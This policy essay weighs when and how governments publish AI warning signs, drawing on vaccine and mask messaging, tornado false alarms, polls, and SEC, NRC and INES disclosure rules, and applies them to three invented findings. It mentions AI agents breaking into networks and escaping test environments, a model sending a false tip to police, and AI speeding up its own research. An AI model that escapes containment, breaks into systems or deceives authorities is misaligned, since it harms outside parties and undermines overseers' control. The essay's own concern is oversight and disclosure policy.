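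Openness may also bring fewer lawsuits than companies expect. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims per patient fell by about a third. There was no comparison group, so other things may have reduced the claims, but the programme at least didn't produce the large increase in lawsuits that a cautious lawyer might have predicted.

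In 2026, Anthropic publicly reported its first three break-ins within a week of finding them, without being promised immunity. This shows that at least one company could be frank without secrecy when it wanted to be, though it doesn't show that companies would report everything.

Embarrassment is harder to deal with, because a truthful report hurts a company that wants to look safe, even if nobody can sue the company. Secrecy protects the company only by keeping customers from learning something they would want to know. That may be acceptable for near misses, which the government would otherwise never hear about, provided that it publishes anonymised lessons and regular totals. Secrecy is a poor choice for a serious break-in, because the victim and the public have a stronger claim to the information and the company should be required to report it anyway.

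Governments can make it more expensive for developers not to report those incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours and a kind of bond, in which developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The size of the payment would matter a great deal. California's maximum fine, for example, is too small to persuade a large AI company to report something that could cost it a major customer.

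## How candour, silence and false alarms affect trust

A government that keeps warning signs confidential may have to explain itself if they leak, and people who learn that officials hid a serious finding may not believe the next official statement about AI. A government could also lose credibility if it published every alarming test result and most turned out to be false alarms. Researchers have studied both problems, mainly for vaccines and severe weather, and have found mostly modest effects.

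### Trust, compliance and trustworthiness

*Compliance and Self-Reporting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of people in the United States, Italy and South Korea, defines trust in government as beliefs about its competence and good faith. Compliance means doing what the government asks. The two often go together, but someone who doesn't trust the agency that recommended a security update can still install it because her employer requires it.

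A government is trustworthy if it is competent and honest. Officials who lie skilfully can keep the public's trust without deserving it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has therefore argued that the aim should be for people to trust the trustworthy, not simply to trust more.

A message can raise one kind of trust and lower another, so "it would damage trust" is an incomplete reason for withholding a finding. Officials who say this may mean that people would stop following advice, or that they would notice the government had made a mistake.

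### Experiments with vaccine messages

In experiments published in 2021 on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues found that openness can raise trust while lowering compliance. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with messages that openly described its good, neutral or bad features. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, openness about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but protected their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust, encouraged conspiracy theories and didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated.

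Candour about AI warning signs should usually reduce compliance less than candour about vaccines did. Health officials wanted people to get vaccinated, and bad news about vaccines discouraged them. An official who announces that a model can break into hospital networks wants hospitals to update their software, and the bad news gives them a reason to do it. Candour can still discourage what the government wants if it wants people to keep using something, such as a public website that an AI agent has broken into, or to welcome AI in general.

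*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. The researchers asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

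Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, and both lost trust after the bad news. The group that had read the confident version lost more and ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the other (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.55). This is a fairly small effect. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the cautious version would be more trusting about 60% of the time.

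The cautious version helped even though it was also wrong, since 40% was outside its range. But the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the softer promises made the difference. Participants also imagined the week between the announcement and the correction. In real life, they might have forgotten the first figure by the time it was corrected.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness didn't make people less willing to take it. When the results later turned out worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than those who hadn't.

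People's own accounts also suggest that incomplete information did some harm. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information was missing. But people often misjudge what changed their minds, so the experiments deserve more weight.

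### How to state uncertainty

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that much depends on how the uncertainty is phrased. They ran four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short news-style texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

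| Wording, compared with a bare figure | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range therefore did almost nothing to reduce trust in the source, while a vague verbal caveat reduced it somewhat. In October 2019 van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Neither a range nor the word "estimated" reduced trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested ranges around COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers but didn't affect trust in the source.

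People's reactions vary around these averages. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a risk estimate given as a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of the opposite.

Officials can also overstate uncertainty. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had correctly said there was no link, but the new version said studies had "not ruled out the possibility" of one. Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old version, the new version or neither. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and trusted the CDC less, whichever party they supported. According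 to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), Böhm's co-authors don't see this as an argument against openness and recommend stating uncertainty in proportion to the evidence.

This research suggests that AI findings are better reported with numbers than with adjectives. METR's range for how much Anthropic had sped up is more informative than "significantly faster" and should reduce trust in METR very little. AISI's count of three successes in ten simulated attacks is better than "the model may be capable of attacks". Companies can be overconfident in the way Batteux and colleagues studied, as Anthropic was in its first account of its break-ins.

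### Trust and infections across countries

Trust might also affect how well a country copes with a disaster. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, after adjusting for factors such as income, altitude and season. Infection rates were lower where people trusted the government more, and also where they trusted one another more. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infection rates.

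If these associations were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8). Raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4).

The study can't show that these links are causal, because it is an observational comparison of whole countries. Denmark, for example, has less corruption than most countries, and low corruption might produce both trust and a competent response to a virus. Trust between people was also closely linked to income equality. Even if trust did prevent infections, the study didn't test whether candour creates trust. The larger figure concerns trust among neighbours and strangers, which a government can't easily change by publishing test results.

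Denmark provided a small natural test of candour in March 2021, when it and several other European countries publicly paused the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots, some of them fatal. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* compared Danish survey answers from shortly before and after the reports and found that people remained willing to be vaccinated. People in a country with less trust to begin with might have reacted worse.

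### The reversal on masks

American officials simplified their early advice on masks and soon had to withdraw it. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the surgeon general, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public from the coronavirus, and that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk. On 3 April the CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public.

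People still disagree about why officials gave the first advice. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said officials had worried about a shortage of medical masks. Critics took this as an admission that officials had lied to protect the supply. Fauci and his defenders replied that the evidence had changed since February, when scientists didn't know how often people without symptoms spread the virus or whether cloth masks worked outside hospitals.

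Both explanations are probably partly true. But the evidence in February justified saying that nobody knew how well masks protected the public, not that masks didn't work. Officials could have admitted this and asked people to leave medical masks for hospitals. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism in the New York Times that March. She pointed out that people would notice the contradiction between saying that masks were useless and saying that doctors urgently needed them.

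It's hard to say how much the reversal on masks reduced trust, because President Trump said he wouldn't wear one in the same briefing where he announced the new advice, and opinions soon divided along party lines. Most people still complied in the short term. In a CDC survey conducted within a week of the change, about 62% of adults who had left home said they had worn a cloth face covering, and by mid-May the figure was 76%. If the reversal did much damage, it was to people's belief in later advice.

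A government could easily repeat this mistake with AI. Suppose a new model can break into ordinary office networks and there aren't enough security consultants to help everyone. Officials might tell small firms they aren't at risk so that hospitals can hire the consultants first. It would be better to say that small firms are at risk, that hospitals need help more urgently, and that firms can take a few precautions themselves in the meantime.

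### Warnings that come to nothing

People may also stop listening to officials who warn too often. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly given false alarms. The mayor told Nautilus, in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, that he drove to the evacuation site each time and saw that "nobody's coming up".

Tornado warnings provide the best statistics, because about 75% of them in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes that struck places with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect is large, but these places may have differed in other ways that the comparison missed.

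Survey results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people there took shelter, but another survey found that it did.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested in a laboratory whether false alarms make people less likely to follow advice. They asked 354 students to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Students who had received more false alarms followed the advice less often. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast helped more, improving both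 compliance and the students' decisions.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they issue a warning, but then they miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters had made this trade-off and that Simmons saw some merit in it.

AI testers face the same choice. Suppose that five of every 100 models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If testers announced every positive result, they would issue about 14 warnings per 100 models, and 68% of the warnings would be false. That is not far from the rate for tornadoes, even though the test is quite accurate. With a stricter test that detected 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, only about 39% of the warnings would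 be false, but testers would miss two of the five dangerous models.

Unlike forecasters, testers can usually repeat a test before they say anything. A second test of a different kind would take a few days and could remove many of the false alarms. This is a good reason for a short delay, unless people are already in danger.

It's also harder to tell when an AI warning was false. A warning that a model can break into hospitals' computers isn't wrong just because nobody uses the model that way, and if hospitals fix their software in response, the warning may look false because it worked. For example, people later mocked the public warnings about computer failures in 2000 as false alarms. Officials can reduce the problem by giving a probability and by recommending precautions that are worthwhile even if the warning is false. A clinic that updates its software after a false alarm is still safer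 against ordinary criminals, whereas sheltering from a tornado that never comes has no such benefit.

### Whom people trust to report AI dangers

Surveys show that Americans want much more disclosure than the law now requires. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, in which 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release. The questions didn't mention drawbacks. Support for publishing everything would probably be lower if pollsters first explained that some results could help criminals, and people might be satisfied with a notice without details.

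Few people trust companies to make these judgements themselves. In a Verasight survey, 43% said the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain aren't fans of the big AI companies.

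Americans don't have much confidence in their government. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of adults trust information from government agencies on any subject. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

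Many people who distrust the government still want it to be in charge of AI. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Verasight's sample, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 16% preferred the companies. People can distrust the government and still not want the companies to decide.

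Independent experts may be the most popular choice. In a 2025 Gallup survey, as summarised by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72% said that independent experts should test AI products for safety. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But these polls covered testing and regulation, not whether people would believe an official warning about a particular model, which may depend on who delivers it.

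### Are capability warnings marketing?

A company that warns that its new model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is capable. Since at least February 2019, critics have complained that such warnings serve as publicity. That month, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Capitol Hill rumour about Anthropic's Mythos warnings is a more recent version of the complaint.

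The critics are right that companies can benefit from these warnings, but a company's motive doesn't determine whether its warning is true. AISI's tests bore out Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, even if the warning also helped sales. Other disclosures are unlikely to attract customers, such as Anthropic's admission that its model had sent a false tip to the police.

A company's warning about its own model is hard to interpret because a company with a less capable model could issue the same one. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would announce a danger 90% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there isn't, its announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%. If an independent tester would also announce a danger 90% of the time when there is one, but only 10% of the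 time when there isn't, its announcement should raise the estimate to about 69%. A reader can therefore reasonably react differently to the same warning from different sources.

A government that repeats a company's warning without checking it adds little except its own reputation, and it will lose some of that reputation if the warning is hype. It should at least say whether its own testers have confirmed the result.

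The messenger also seems to matter to the public. After the CDC began giving vaccine advice that conflicted with that of medical associations, a University of Pennsylvania survey found that Americans were more likely to trust the American Medical Association on vaccines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid conflicting vaccine recommendations, Americans are less likely to trust Trump's CDC* (2025). Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports that 50% of people trusted the CDC, compared with 70% for local health agencies and 66% for state ones, down from 80% for state agencies a year earlier. These polls measure whom people say they trust, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave people the same warning from different messengers.

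AI warnings don't yet have an obvious equivalent of the local health department. In Verasight's poll, 30% trusted the US government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe and 14% trusted Anthropic more, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Most people have probably never heard of METR or AISI, so if either issued a warning, the public would rely heavily on journalists to explain why anyone should believe it. Independent testers could start to build a reputation before an emergency by publishing dull results as well as alarming ones. If the public had seen AISI report that 20 models lacked a certain capability, its announcement that the next model had it would be much harder to dismiss as hype.

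## Rules for deciding what to publish and when

Officials who learn of a warning sign may have only a few days to decide whom to tell, and the company involved will often ask them to say nothing. A rule agreed in advance makes the decision quicker and less open to pressure. Governments could publish by default with narrow exceptions, keep findings confidential by default but publish summaries, split each finding into parts for different audiences, or leave the decision to an independent body.

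### Publishing by default

Sissela Bok's view that governments should have to justify their secrets leads naturally to a rule of publishing by default. In AI, Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal comes closest to this rule, since the public would learn of each major new capability when a company first observes it. The exceptions are harder to define. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, has worked out detailed exceptions for disclosures about hacking.

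Since December 2023, most listed companies that suffer a cyber incident have had to decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material (roughly, whether a reasonable investor would want to know about it). If it is, the company has four business days to publish a notice describing the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It can omit technical details that would hinder its response.

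A company could still stall by putting off a decision on whether an incident is material. The SEC tried to prevent this in *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023), where it wrote that postponing a committee meeting or extending internal deadlines to gain time would count as unreasonable delay, and that a company may know an incident is material before it knows the incident's full extent. An AI law could use similar wording for cases like OpenAI's in May 2026, when staff saw agents misbehaving weeks before anyone understood what was happening.

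Only the Attorney General can postpone the notice for security reasons, by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can renew it for another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days needs an order from the SEC. AT&T, for example, learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company told the public 84 days after it learned of the theft.

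Many companies asked the SEC to let them contain an attack before disclosing it. The SEC refused because the notice wouldn't include the kind of detail that attackers can exploit. It accepted that the notice might still tip off the attackers, but thought investors' need for the information justified the risk.

That reasoning applies less well to AI, because the system at risk may belong to someone else. If the four-day period had started when OpenAI documented the Medicare breach on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 18 August, before Services Australia knew its portal had a flaw. An AI version of the rule should require the company to tell the victim first, and let it leave the victim's name out of the notice until the flaw is fixed.

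In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April to rescind its cyber incident disclosure rule, arguing that older, more general disclosure rules are enough. They also want to abolish a companion rule that makes companies describe how they manage cyber risks, because they think such details belong in confidential reports to regulators and that the published descriptions are too similar. AI notices could become boilerplate too, if a company reused the same reassuring paragraph for every incident. Companies were still filing notices under the incident rule that summer. River Financial Corp filed one on 25 June 2026 and then amended it three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings. Such amendments let a company publish early and correct the details later.

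### What nuclear regulators publish

The SEC's threshold depends on what matters to investors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, publishes reports of events that are far more routine. Operators have one, four or eight hours to report an event, depending on its type, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. The agency normally posts the report on its public website by the next business day. Its archive of these reports goes back to 1999.

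Many of the events are minor, such as a safety system switching on when it was supposed to. Publishing them still helps journalists and local residents learn what an ordinary month looks like and notice when something unusual happens, whereas the public has no such baseline for AI agents.

The nuclear industry thinks the NRC requires too many reports. In 2018 its trade association asked the agency to drop all immediate reports of events that aren't emergencies. In the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), staff proposed dropping six types, including reports that a plant had sent a radioactively contaminated person to hospital. They estimated a net saving of about $3.7 million over the life of the rule. The events would no longer appear in the public notices, and one staff member formally objected that this went against the agency's principle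 of openness. The saving seems small for an industry of this size, but the staff had a fair point that some reports need no prompt action from anyone. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NRC was renewing its reporting forms without changing how operators use them.

Regulators also need a way to tell the public how serious an event is. In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to do this. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The NRC describes Levels 1 to 3 as incidents and Levels 4 to 7 as accidents. Events with no safety significance are rated zero. Countries are encouraged to share events that are rated Level 2 or above, or are of international public interest,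 through a website where the IAEA publicly lists the past year's events.

INES covers near misses, because the rating depends on weakened defences as well as harm to people and loss of control over radioactive material. An AI scale could similarly consider harm to outsiders, loss of control over the system, and how many safeguards were left. An agent that reached the open internet and did nothing there would then score above zero. A scale would also help governments handle a large number of reports. If developers reported 1,000 escapes a year and each level were ten times rarer than the one below, about 900 would be at Level 1, 90 at Level 2, nine at Level 3 and one at Level 4. A government could publish individual notices from Level 2 upwards, about two a week, and count the rest in a quarterly table.

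Early ratings can be wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at Level 4, then raised it to Level 5 within a week and to Level 7 a month after the earthquake. IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) therefore recommends against using a rating to decide on an emergency response. Officials likewise shouldn't wait for a score before warning anyone about an AI finding. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* adds that the scale isn't meant for comparing operators' safety. People would still use an AI scale to compare companies, which could be unfair to a developer that finds more incidents because it searches its logs more thoroughly than its rivals.

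### Confidential by default

California, New York and Illinois keep incident reports confidential and promise an anonymised annual summary. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for dangerous capabilities also starts with confidential reports, so that defenders can prepare before the public finds out. The best argument for confidentiality is that companies will report more, particularly near misses.

Its main weakness is that nothing makes the secrecy end. Nobody has to decide that a report should stay secret, because that happens automatically.

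American health privacy rules combine a report to a regulator with a duty to warn people. A hospital that loses patients' records must tell those patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the hospital must also tell prominent media outlets. Police can ask for a delay, but the hospital can wait the full period they want only if the request is in writing and says how long the delay should last. An AI law could similarly require a short public notice about serious incidents while keeping the full report confidential.

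### Splitting the finding

CSET, a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, proposes different rules for different kinds of information. Companies would publish the specification describing how they want a model to behave. They would also publish how they assess and manage risks, with enough evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions. The public would also learn who has access to frontier capabilities, especially those, such as hacking and military strategy, that could help a few people gain power.

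More sensitive information, such as new capabilities and incidents of harm, could go to a government body like CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. That body could, for example, pass a report of improved hacking ability to the Department of Homeland Security so that the department could prepare defences. CSET also suggests the government might want "strategic ambiguity" about frontier capabilities, at least while policymakers work out a response.

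CSET recognises the drawbacks of this and sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information, because civil society could respond to it and too much secrecy could make other countries suspicious. But it sets no date for ending the ambiguity. Both bodies it suggests are also in the Commerce Department, so they share its conflict of interest. The division is a good one, but it needs a deadline and a more neutral arbiter.

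Charnock and colleagues apply a similar division to models that companies use internally. Companies would, for instance, publish the kinds of task a model does but share the exact research pipeline only with regulators and trusted outsiders. This avoids an all-or-nothing choice, although companies will be tempted to keep anything embarrassing from the public.

### An independent body

Someone other than the company and the department involved could decide what goes in each part. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting in New York, with strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. GovAI wants independent investigations. Both proposals mainly concern collecting and examining evidence, but independence would be valuable too when officials decide whether to publish it.

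A US government advisory panel faced a similar decision in biology. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that two journals leave important methods out of papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, although six of the 18 voting members still opposed publishing one of the papers in full. Both papers came out that year. One problem with the original advice was that nobody had a workable way to share the missing methods with only the scientists who needed them. So a body that withholds information needs a secure way to share it with the people who need it, and its members may disagree even after reading the same evidence.

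Finding independent members would also be hard. The contributors to Ziosi and colleagues' guide to California's law include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, who now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't show that anyone behaved badly. But a body with power over publication would need rules against its members taking jobs at AI companies soon after they leave. It might also need some members from medicine, nuclear safety or the courts.

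### Who controls the delay

Several of these designs differ more in how a delay ends than in what people first hear.

| Design | Who controls the delay | Longest delay | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Attorney General | 120 days without an SEC order | Attorney General at each renewal, then the SEC |
| NRC event notices | NRC | Normally until the next business day | No routine delay to review |
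| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No limit for individual reports | No set review |
| CSET's proposal | Government | "At least temporarily" | Not specified |
| Project Zero's 2025 policy | Google's researchers | About 120 days | Publication is automatic |
| US government's secret software flaws | Board of officials | No limit | The same board, every year |

A delay that expires unless someone renews it is better than one that continues until someone stops it, because busy officials may forget about a file, and an expiring delay then ends in publication. The people who renew it shouldn't all work for the agency that asked for it, because that agency has already made up its mind. The SEC's design is the best of these for keeping the existence of an AI finding secret, but some technical details should stay secret much longer. A government could also publish how many delays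 are in force, which would make its use of secrecy public without revealing any particular finding.

### Three invented findings

The table applies these ideas to three made-up cases. "Day one" means the day officials have confirmed a finding and told anyone who needs to act on it immediately.

| Finding | Day one | After a fix or fixed period | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen and has no reliable safeguard | That such a model exists, how serious testers think the danger is, and whether outsiders can use it | Within 120 days: the model's name, overall test results and what the government did | The pathogen, the prompts and the steps the model helped with |
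| An agent left its test environment and harmed no one | The developer, the date, which limit the agent broke, and that nobody has found any harm | Once the gap is closed: how the agent got out, how long staff took to notice, and selected logs | Passwords and any private data the agent saw |
| AI research is accelerating sharply | The estimated speed-up with a range, and how much of the evidence is secret | In stages over a year: test scores, relative growth in computing power, and the reasoning | Model weights and details of the company's security |

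### The pathogen

Suppose the model is still inside the company. Under a publish-by-default rule, the public would hear about the warning sign within days unless a senior official signed a delay. Under the state laws, the public would probably hear nothing unless the company released the model. CSET's strategic ambiguity could hide even the model's existence. An independent panel might split on whether to publish, as one did over bird flu.

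A short notice seems right here, so that people can ask why the company built the model and whether the government is preparing. The notice might encourage someone to steal the model, so a delay of a few weeks would be reasonable if the company needs to improve its security.

The timing changes if outsiders already have access to the model. If customers are using it, the company should first withdraw it or restrict the dangerous requests, which might take a day, and officials can then publish the notice. If anyone can download the model, nobody can withdraw it, and a notice could lead attackers to it. This is the strongest case for waiting the full 120 days so that specialists can prepare, but officials should publish sooner if people begin discussing the capability openly.

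Officials should set a date for publishing a warning sign rather than promise to publish it "after a fix", because a reliable safeguard may never be found and the promise could then mean permanent silence. They can withhold a dangerous biological recipe indefinitely, because the public can judge the government's decision without it. A few biologists with security clearances can check the testers' work, and publishing the steps would help people who want to cause harm for years.

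### The agent that got out

An agent might find an open connection during a test, look at a few pages on another company's server and stop. Telling the public about this would be much easier to justify, because the developer can close the connection in an afternoon.

A rule modelled on the SEC's might produce no notice. The escape did no damage, so the developer could reasonably decide that it wasn't material to investors. The NRC's approach would work better, because the operators it regulates report certain events whether or not anyone gets hurt. The threshold for reporting can therefore matter more than whether the rule favours openness.

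Supporters of confidentiality would publish the lesson without the developer's name, as NASA does for pilots who report safety problems. That makes sense when staff stop an agent inside the developer's own network. If the agent enters someone else's system, that system's owner and the public are entitled to know who was responsible. AISI published a report on its own escaped agent within a week, so a first notice of such an incident should take no longer. The test questions can stay private until the developer retires the test.

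### Faster research

Suppose a company's records show that its models are improving three times as fast as they were a year earlier, mostly because AI does the research. There is no flaw to fix, and criminals would gain almost nothing from the news. The main objections to publishing it concern rivals and hostile states.

The rules differ sharply on when information can be withheld and who decides. The SEC's rule allows delayed disclosure for national security and public safety but not for trade secrets, so a company couldn't use it merely to protect its lead. Officials might still invoke national security by arguing that the news would spur China on. Under a rule requiring only confidential reporting, regulators could receive the evidence for months without voters hearing about it. METR's assessment of Anthropic separated public from confidential findings, but Anthropic controlled the redactions.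 An independent body with legal powers could overrule a company that redacted too much.

Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company reveals it has moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. This is a good reason to delay publishing the exact figures, but a weak reason to hide the headline estimate from voters and legislators.

The first notice should also state roughly how many people can use the company's best internal models. CSET and Charnock and colleagues both want more openness about access, and this openness matters more when a small group may be pulling far ahead of everyone else. It would also help to include the company's plans for another speedup in research, since Ziosi and colleagues list AI that fully automates its own development among the challenges California still has to address.

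Fixed deadlines protect the public less as research accelerates. If progress is three times as fast, a 120-day delay covers as much progress as 360 days did before, and by the time the public hears about the models in the report, the company may have replaced them. For this kind of finding, 30 days would be a better limit for the headline estimate, and officials should shorten it if the pace increases again.
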